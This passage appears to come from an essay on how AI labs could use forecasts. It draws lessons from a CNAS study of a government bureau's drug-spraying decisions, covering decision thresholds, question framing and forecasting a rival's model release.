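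The bureau also found it hard to turn a probability into a decision. It could compare the costs of its options, but the benefits depended on a secretive drug trade and on political reactions that were hard to value. CNAS recommends helping clients put numbers on such benefits. A lab could do this by setting a threshold before it sees any forecasts. In an invented version of the bureau's problem, keeping money in reserve costs $1 million in lost manual work, and being unprepared for a return to spraying costs $8 million. The reserve is worthwhile if the chance of spraying is above 1 in 8, or 12.5%. A rise in the forecast from 5% to 20% would therefore change the decision, but a further rise to 60% would not.

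Last, CNAS found that the office running the programs had no planning staff of its own to work out which questions to ask. In a lab, the people who set launch dates and safeguards would need to help write the questions. They would also need to record what they would do without the forecasts, so that people could tell afterwards whether the forecasts had made a difference.

For a lab, the most useful part of this case may be how the bureau framed its question. The bureau asked about another government's decision rather than the effects of its own spending. That decision would determine which of the bureau's options was best, and anyone could check the outcome by a known date. An AI lab could similarly ask whether a rival will release a comparable model within six months. If that is very likely whatever the lab does, holding back its own model will keep the capability from the public only briefly.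 The lab could score this forecast whether it released or waited. Its choice might still influence the rival, but the outcome wouldn't show by how much.
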